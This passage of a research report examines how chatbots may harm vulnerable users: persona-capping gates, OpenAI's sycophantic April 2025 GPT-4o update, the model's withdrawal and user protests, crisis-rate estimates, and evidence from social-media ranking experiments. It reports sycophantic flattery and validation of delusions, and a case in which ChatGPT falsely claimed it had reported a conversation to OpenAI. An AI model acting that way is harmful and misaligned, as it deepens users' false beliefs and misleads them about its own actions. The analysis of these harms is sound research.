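Lee and colleagues' gate detects the topic of a prompt, which works best when that topic is unlike any other. They found it easier to confine a model to hate speech than to legal opinions, because legal questions are closer in meaning to other requests. Siu and colleagues' gate for social bias misfired for a similar reason. Most harms to vulnerable users are also hard to separate by topic. A philosophy student and a person losing touch with reality may both ask whether a chatbot is conscious, and a novelist, a nurse and a person in danger may all ask about suicide. A topic gate that checks one message at a time will also miss a conversation whose direction is worrying but whose individual messages are all innocuous.

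A gate on the state of the model, such as the cap, can react to how the model is answering rather than to the topic. The philosophy student could then have a sober discussion without triggering it. But distance from the Assistant persona is only a rough sign of danger. In Lu and colleagues' tests, its correlation with harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant.

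The more serious gap is that these corrections can miss harm the Assistant does in its usual character. In Shah and colleagues' tests, Llama-8B was far more sycophantic as the plain assistant than when it played a character. If larger models behave similarly, pulling one back towards the Assistant could leave its sycophancy unchanged or increase it. Eugene Torres's chatbot may have kept agreeing with him without any dramatic change of persona.

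Slow drift is a problem for some model-state gates but not others. The cap applies the same limit to every fragment of text, so it works the same way whether the model reaches that limit suddenly or over 200 messages. An alarm that compares the model with its own recent behaviour could miss a change that happens gradually or early. In 57 long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that drift mostly appeared by the first measurements and then stayed level, so a baseline taken a few minutes into a session might already be abnormal. No gate of this type can detect a drift in the user's beliefs while the model's manner stays the same, as happened with Chandra and colleagues' simulated users.

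The third option is to detect the *state of the user*, as some companies do when they route distressed users to a different model or estimate users' ages. This comes closest to measuring susceptibility, but a label such as "vulnerable" may be too coarse to determine what should change. *Beyond Her* (2026) compared users of role-play companions by their mental health. With a romantic companion, anxious users' short-term emotional scores rose by 0.82 points, while those of users with several risks at once fell by 0.12. Neither change was significant at the 5% level. If the pattern is real, taking the romantic companion away from every vulnerable user would also take it away from some people it helps.

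User-state gates also depend on what people reveal. For example, neither a screening questionnaire nor his first messages would have identified Torres as at risk. Others may hide their distress because they fear losing access to the chatbot. A model-state gate may not help much with such users. The latest message largely predicts the model's position on the Assistant Axis, so when a user seems calm, that position will often look normal too.

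Developers can combine the three signals and act when any one of them appears. That would catch more cases but produce more false alarms, which is tolerable only if the correction is mild. They should probably also keep the result of a user-state gate out of the model's input, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments the cue that the model learned to exploit was a short description of vulnerable users.

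### Warmth and role-play under a cap

Unchanged capability scores are weak evidence that users would still like a capped model. Only one of Lu and colleagues' four capability tests, the one for emotional intelligence, concerned soft skills, and a model can identify a user's feelings correctly and still give an answer that offers no comfort. Even a test built for companionship may not show whether users would like a model. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores ten abilities, including validation and emotional understanding, but deliberately leaves out warmth and humour as matters of style.

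There is reason to expect ordinary kindness to survive a cap. In Llama, the default Assistant resembles traits such as "supportive" and "patient". When Lu and colleagues took models that had not yet been trained as assistants and steered them towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly and kind. Danilov and colleagues found that a component that makes Gemma validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of conversations for the assistant and for all four characters they tested. Validation evidently doesn't depend on leaving the Assistant persona, so a cap would probably preserve it, but may also do little about validation that goes too far.

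More intimate or exuberant warmth is at greater risk. Steering towards the Assistant made one of those models less likely to call itself energetic, outgoing or enthusiastic, and "romantic" is among the traits least like Gemma's default. A user who wants a considerate adviser might notice no difference, but someone who has talked to an affectionate companion every evening for a year might feel that a stranger had replaced it.

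Role-play is the clearest potential loss. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role of a shady information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives, which suggests that a capped model can still take on a character, at least nominally. However, requests to write in a particular voice are among the messages that push a model away from the Assistant, so the cap will act on fiction as well as on dangerous conversations. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the components behind immersive role-play, Gemma's characters became simpler and its writing read like an assistant attempting a story. They used strong steering on a small model, and a cap could be gentler. The damage would also vary by character, since one of those components was active in 45% of conversations when Gemma played an English teacher, but in at least 97% when it played a dog, a robot or a janitor.

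To measure these losses, researchers could show regular users pairs of capped and uncapped replies, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. The pairs should come from companionship and fiction as well as from crises, and researchers should record how strongly the cap acted in each. Even if the cap makes fiction much worse, switching it off whenever a user asks for a story would let through many of the prompts it was tested against, because those prompts also begin by asking the model to play a character.

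## What happened when chatbot companies changed the trait

Chatbot companies have changed how their products talk to hundreds of millions of people, sometimes by accident. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI made it more sycophantic, reversed the change within days, and later withdrew the model despite protests from users who loved it.

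### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

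OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

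The update did well on the standard tests before its release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and the people who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. The company gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

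OpenAI's A/B test was a proper experiment that measured the wrong outcomes. Thumbs ratings and usage can show whether people enjoy a model, but a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well enjoy it too. In Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions.

The episode is the best real-world evidence that comfort and flattery can share a training signal, but it rests on OpenAI's own "early assessment" of several changes made together. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with every change except the ratings and compare the two versions. Neither account mentions such a test.

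Most users may have lost nothing when OpenAI reversed the update, if it had made ChatGPT more flattering than they liked. Many of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied found ChatGPT's opening compliments irritating, and one reported screaming inside after every response. But those complaints date from the second half of 2025, after the reversal, so they concern later versions. Satisfaction figures from the weeks before and after the reversal would be better evidence, but OpenAI gave none.

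### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

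That 0.1% may understate the demand. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports campaigners' objections that free users could not select GPT-4o at all and that the system kept switching paying users to GPT-5. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% is a few hundred thousand people. These users had chosen to use GPT-4o, so by February 2026 a measure that formally applied to everyone took the model away from those who valued it most.

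The campaign has asked for less and less. It first asked for GPT-4o back, then for OpenAI to stop routing its users to other models, then for the model's weights, and most recently for a promise not to delete them. About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the requests for the weights.

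Developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027. Neither is quite the model that people miss. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the interface once offered the version then running in ChatGPT, but OpenAI removed it in February 2026, and the newest remaining version dates from November 2024.

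Wu also collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings.

Other samples give different proportions. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai had two people code 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers 150 posts from around the same time. In that sample, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts expressed attachment or emotional dependency.

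All three samples consist largely of people who cared enough to post, and a few of them posted a lot. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's averaged almost ten per account. The studies show what the protesters felt they had lost, but not how many other users lost the same thing without posting about it or never noticed the change.

One critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* treated the protests as evidence against the model, arguing that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. But people would fight for a chatbot that was good for them as well as for one that had captured them, so the campaign doesn't show which one GPT-4o was.

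### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* with 14 scripted ten-turn conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to the chatbot. They ran each script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and had a language model score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

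Empathy scores hardly differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, but the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and by two points in the script about panic attacks.

The spread of the scores matters more for rare, severe harm than the average. GPT-4o's crisis scores had a standard deviation of 2.26, compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini, so its failures were much worse than its average. In a script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

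If these results hold, OpenAI made its models better at noticing danger without making them less empathetic. But there are reasons for caution. Keeman and Keeman used their own company's scoring tool and tested the models through the programming interface rather than in ChatGPT. They also instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in the models' default warmth. Empathy scores were typically 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show.

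The scale may also not have measured what users missed. A reply can acknowledge a feeling correctly and still sound unfamiliar to someone who has spent a year with GPT-4o's jokes and emoji. Users who said "empathy" may have meant familiarity, which no new model can offer at first.

### When withdrawing a trait does harm

In an earlier example, the developer of the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from the chatbot in 2023. Lai summarises a case study in which users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt grief and betrayal. Keeman and Keeman describe a Harvard Business School study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion above those with close friends and below only those with close family. About 37% called the companion a partner. When an update abruptly changed the companion's behaviour, users reported loss, betrayal and emotional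 harm.

These reports come from people who were upset enough to speak, and there was no comparison group whose Replika stayed the same. But it is fairly clear that the update caused the grief, which followed the change and was about it. It is hard to think of anything else that would have made many users mourn the same companion in the same weeks. It is much less certain how long the distress lasted and how many users felt it.

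The simple welfare model from the discussion of dose-response curves leaves this cost out. It compares life at one dose with life at another and treats the move between them as free. For attached users, the move itself hurts. Suppose that a trait does an average of H units of harm per user each month, that its benefit is worth B, and that withdrawing it costs T once. Withdrawal then pays off after

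months needed = T / (H − B)

provided that H is greater than B. If H is 3, B is 2 and T is 6, it takes six months. A developer who had never introduced the trait would have been better off from the first day, so the same evidence of harm can justify keeping a trait out of a new product without justifying its sudden removal from an old one.

T also depends on how the company behaves. OpenAI gave users no notice they could act on in August 2025, and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Nearly a third of the reasoned posts in Wu's sample appealed to users' rights rather than to the model's qualities. A longer transition, or a way to carry a shared history over to the next model, might therefore have reduced the distress without keeping the sycophancy.

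### The same people are at risk and benefit

A targeted mitigation would avoid most of these losses if sycophancy harmed and helped different people, but Noshin and colleagues give reason to think the two groups overlap. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025, and read a selection of them to identify themes.

People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem were among those who defended ChatGPT's agreeableness. One defender, a self-described mental health practitioner, praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support had taken courage. Other users said that nearly the same groups, isolated people and people with mental health problems, were most likely to become dependent on the chatbot's validation. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics on request and kept them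 stuck in a spiral of worry.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10.0% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9.5% was negative. The similarity of these figures means little, because the researchers counted emotional words near terms such as "flattery" instead of reading each comment. They also could not check what people said about their own health. The overlap is therefore a pattern in what people say about themselves and others, and clinical records might show something different.

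If it is real, a gate that detects vulnerable users will catch both those whom validation helps and those whom it harms. Knowing that someone is lonely or traumatised doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. The parent in a violent home and a person who believes that strangers are stealing their thoughts may both be frightened and isolated, but a good reply would support the parent's reading of events and gently decline to support the other person's. The gate therefore has to assess what the chatbot is about to validate, which requires some view of whether it is true.

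### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week. OpenAI also reported that retraining GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 clinicians had cut the share of replies that fell short of its own guidelines by 65% to 80%.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
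|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs each week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor replies, live conversations | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies meeting guidelines, automated test | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

These small percentages of users amount to large numbers of people. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the announcement, puts the number with signs of psychosis or mania at roughly 560,000 a week. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had not changed, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Some people belong to more than one group.

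Such rates are hard to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people wrongly, and when a condition is rare, these false positives can outnumber the real cases. If the true rate of psychosis or mania were 0.02% and the detector caught every case but also flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would report 0.07%. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. That figure looks similar to OpenAI's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it counts conversations instead of people and describes what the chatbot might do to a user rather than the user's condition.

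A real gate would have to be very accurate because so few users are at risk. Among a million users, about 700 are at risk of psychosis or mania. A gate with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 630 of them along with 9,993 other people, so only 6% of its flags would be correct. Across 900 million users, it would wrongly flag about 9 million people a week. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

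The measured improvement depends a good deal on whether an automated test or clinicians assessed the replies. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of replies that broke the guidelines fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians who compared replies from the new GPT-5 and GPT-4o found a reduction of 39%. For emotional reliance, the automated test showed a reduction of 94% and clinicians found 42%. The two results were close only for suicide, at 61% and 52%.

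Different baselines could explain some of this, because the automated test compared the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The choice of test cases probably matters too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A model tends to look worse than it is on questions chosen because it failed them, so almost any replacement will seem to improve. The clinicians' judgement is the most independent of the three measures, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins.

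If replies to people in crisis really improved by 40% to 50%, that would be a considerable achievement for a measure that leaves most conversations unchanged. But all three methods were based on grading the chatbot's replies, and none involved following users to find out whether better replies helped them afterward.

### Targeted measures in use

This kind of retraining is loosely targeted, because the same model answers everyone and learns to respond differently when it detects distress. Since September 2025, OpenAI has also used *routing*, which switches a sensitive conversation to a different model, whereas activation capping corrects the model already in use. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that month that the system could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 mid-chat, regardless of which model the user had selected.

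Users of GPT-4o noticed the routing and started a petition against it. In Wu's sample, 4,540 posts, or 8% of those clear enough to classify, were mainly about routing and similar interventions, and often described the chatbot as more rigid or less capable afterwards. We can't tell from the complaints how often the router was wrong, but they suggest why it was unpopular. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", and far more people discuss their feelings than are in danger. For those who chose GPT-4o to talk about their feelings, a router triggered by emotional topics affects much of what they value, so it feels as if the whole chatbot has changed.

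OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes another measure, *safety summaries*, which addresses risks that build up slowly. When a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others, a separate model writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time, so it can interpret a request that looks innocent on its own in light of what the user said before.

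OpenAI reports that in its hardest tests, when the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The company also checked whether the change made replies worse for ordinary users, which few others have done. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is good for most users, but it was likely, since the summaries should rarely affect an everyday chat. Users whose summaries contain mistakes have the most to lose. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain errors, and an error can carry over from one conversation to the next.

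Other measures depend on the user's age. By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most of its markets to estimate whether a user is under 18. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their children's, and they can receive safety notifications. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

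Age is easier to define than vulnerability, and age-based limits on social media rest on the same reasoning. But age only roughly predicts who is susceptible. A ban on minors removes any comfort a lonely fifteen-year-old found in a chatbot along with the danger, and it does nothing for adults such as Eugene Torres. OpenAI and Character.AI could test their measures by counting how many adults are wrongly classified as children and how many teenagers are missed, and by checking whether crises among minors become less common or move to other products. Their announcements don't include such figures.

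### Detecting a risk and acting on it

An accurate detector protects people only if it triggers a response. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. OpenAI had already reversed the April update by then, so returning to the earlier GPT-4o was not enough to prevent such episodes.

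Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts and analysed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), using classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two months before Brooks's episode. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement, and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. A tool that could recognise the pattern therefore already existed, but nothing interrupted the conversation. When Brooks became suspicious, ChatGPT told him that it had reported the matter to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do.

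How useful these classifiers would be as a gate depends on how often they fire in harmless conversations. They detect agreement and praise, which a sycophantic model gives to nearly everyone, so an alarm triggered by a single message would go off constantly. An alarm would go off much less often if it required hundreds of such messages over several days, along with signs that the user was sleeping less or making ever larger claims. It would probably still have flagged Brooks's conversation in the first week or two.

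The system could then respond mildly, either by starting a fresh conversation, since long ones seem to make the problem worse, or by passing the user to a model with no history of agreeing with him. Either step would only slightly inconvenience a user flagged by mistake. A person would need to review only the rarer cases that persisted.

### Why nobody knows how often chatbots cause serious harm

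OpenAI's weekly percentages are easy to mistake for the rate at which ChatGPT harms people. They measure *prevalence*, the share of users who show signs of a condition in a given period. *Incidence* is the rate at which new cases begin. When both are steady,

prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

The yearly rate of new episodes implied by a prevalence of 0.07% depends on how long an episode of psychosis or mania shows in a user's messages. If it shows for four weeks, about 0.9% of users have a new episode each year, which is 13 times the 0.07% implied if it shows for a whole year.

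Neither figure would show what the chatbot had caused, because psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and people who have them also use ChatGPT. If the chatbot had caused or worsened 1% of the cases in the October estimate, it would have harmed about 5,600 people in that week's count. At 20%, the number would be 112,000. The published data don't favour either number. Case collections such as the Human Line Project's, and the lawsuits that a Californian court is now handling together, describe in detail what happened to particular people but can't provide a rate.

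OpenAI may already hold the data for a better estimate. In August 2025, free users lost GPT-4o for good while paying users soon got it back. If GPT-4o caused crises, signs of crisis should have fallen more among free users than among paying ones. The company could calculate

effect = (change among paying users) − (change among free users)

which removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the season or a story in the news. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in step, and that may not be true, because people who pay tend to use the product more. Only some paying users went back to GPT-4o, which would dilute the effect. Even so, with hundreds of millions of users, it could detect a change far too small for any trial to find.

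Outsiders can't make this calculation because the companies control access to the conversations, decide which harms to count and choose when to publish. OpenAI is making these choices while defending itself in court. Its three categories leave out some of the harms found in experiments or reported by users, such as becoming less willing to apologise after a quarrel or believing that one's ordinary ideas are works of genius. A company could report honestly on every category it chose and still miss a harm it hadn't thought to define.

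## Evidence from recommender systems

A *recommender system* selects which existing posts or videos each user sees, and in what order. Chatbot companies decide who gets which version of their product, but outsiders can change a social media feed with a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. Researchers have used such extensions to run randomised experiments on feeds people were already using.

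### Why engagement ranking promotes good and bad items

Most platforms rank items largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent and likes. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple system of this kind gives each action a weight and calculates

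score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted chance of the action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. An insult aimed at the user's political opponents, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.45 and appears first. A question that starts a useful discussion also benefits from the weight on replies, so reducing that weight would lower both the insult and the question in the ranking. Harm and value also shared a signal when researchers trained chatbots on user ratings.

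Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all angry ones. Facebook had given such responses more weight to bring people closer together. The researchers suggest this may have promoted hostility instead.

### When more use means less welfare

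A company that only wants to please its users can still serve them badly by maximising use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest would rather have had the bowl taken away.

In their model, a user looks at items one at a time. The user's considered side ("system 2") gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that this side still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the user's impulsive side ("system 1"), and the user then moves on to the next item anyway. On average,

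welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those consumed after the user has had enough. Users who expect negative welfare stay away altogether. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the results are:

| Impulsive appeal (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
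| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, the company sees use almost double, but the user's welfare falls nearly to zero. Then the user suddenly quits. If the company had instead made its content rewarding for longer, by raising q to 0.95 and keeping p at 0, sessions would have lasted 20 items and welfare would have been 20. The company can't distinguish these two changes by session length alone.

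Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad. If v rises with p as v = 2 + 0.4p, welfare peaks at 11 when p is 0.5, but sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.93, where welfare is zero. A company that maximises use will therefore exceed the best dose, which is the same risk that follows from dose-response reasoning about chatbots.

The same feed can also have a different p for different users. If p is 0.5 for 99% of users and 0.9 for the rest, average welfare is 8.92, barely below the 9 that most users get. The susceptible 1% have a welfare of only 1, but their long sessions make them look like the users who like the product most.

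The model assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit, so nobody who keeps visiting expects to be worse off than if they stayed away. It describes wasted evenings well, but it can't describe a harm that the user doesn't foresee, such as a delusion.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in a mixed order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from that of users' choices about whom to follow.

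The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets but also slightly happier, so the ranking promoted some enjoyable content.

When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the ranked ones only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the unranked ones overall. They rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than unranked political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, at least, the extra time didn't show that people were getting what they wanted, and a platform could show fewer of the angriest political tweets without making most users less satisfied.

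The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the user's opponents.

A small change largely fixed this. Users could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets had equal scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility towards opponents fell sharply, and users didn't see more of their own side than in the other feeds. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and they never showed anyone the new feeds, so we don't know how much people would have used them.

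Asking users what they prefer, like collecting thumbs-up ratings, is a poor safeguard against harm to a vulnerable few. YouTube surveys viewers about videos they have watched, but it acknowledges in an account of its recommendation system that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the earth is flat.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how changing people's feeds affects their attitudes. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users used a browser extension for ten days. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed.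 In another, it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that participants whose flagged posts were moved down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. They also felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those shown extra flagged posts saw 23% more of them and felt 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but neither experiment had a significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

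The 91% cut and the 23% increase had roughly equal effects, although the cut should have had about four times the effect if harm were proportional to exposure. This may be because the added posts differed from the removed ones, since the researchers took them from other participants' feeds and matched them to the reader's politics. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ greatly.

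The two versions report different results on engagement. The earlier one found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the like rate was 4.15% with hostile posts demoted and 4.96% in the control group, and the repost rate was 0.46% compared with 0.74%. Differences that large would matter to a company, so the lack of significance mostly reflects a small sample. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Reducing hostility therefore seems to have reduced use slightly. Users may hardly have felt the change, as about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

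In this report's terms, demoting flagged posts is a targeted mitigation that acts on items instead of people, with the language model as its gate. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment, partly because Piccardi and colleagues had selected users with political feeds. At that base rate, a gate with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct for 91% of the posts it flagged. The same gate would be correct for only 6% of the ChatGPT users it flagged for psychosis or mania. Mistakes in the feed would also matter less, because moving a harmless post down does little damage.

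### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. The methods ranged from ranking constructive posts higher to adding news from reliable sources. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five methods or to an unchanged feed on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election.

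Across the five methods, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations.

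The fall in hostility is less certain than the effects on experience and on time spent on X. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and the fall in hostility was significant only at the 5% level. Even if none of the methods worked, ten tests at that level would produce an average of one false positive in every two such studies. Still, hostility fell under all five methods, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

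There was no detectable effect on wellbeing or on support for partisan violence. Violence is the closest of these outcomes to a tail harm, but a survey of a few thousand people's attitudes is very weak evidence about the rare person who might act on them. Both experiments mainly measured a mild harm spread over many users.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. A platform that changed everyone's feed might achieve more, and Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and other prominent users would adapt by posting more constructively. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

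### How concentrated exposure is

Exposure to extreme content is far more concentrated than exposure to ordinary political hostility. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tracked the web browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" YouTube channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

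| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched any video | 15% | 6% |
| Participants responsible for 80% of the time spent | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Views by people subscribed to a channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% |

The 0.6% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about seven people in the sample. Concentration isn't unique to harmful content, since 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of views of mainstream news channels. The "alternative" category is also broad, and the podcaster Joe Rogan alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time spent on it.

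Ordinary viewers rarely reached this content by following recommendations. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation from a milder type of channel to an alternative or extremist one without already subscribing to a channel of that type. For extremist channels alone, the figure was 1%. About half of all views of both types came from links outside YouTube. People who had expressed the most hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched far more of these videos two years later, which suggests that many viewers already held such attitudes. But Chen and colleagues note that YouTube may have radicalised some of them before the study began.

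Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) also argue, in a review of behavioural research titled *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and that algorithms aren't mainly responsible for it. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites. Other researchers disagree about the scale of the problem. In a *Nature* commentary cited by *Scientific American*, they call misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Both sides could be right, because a small audience can cause serious harm even when average exposure is low.

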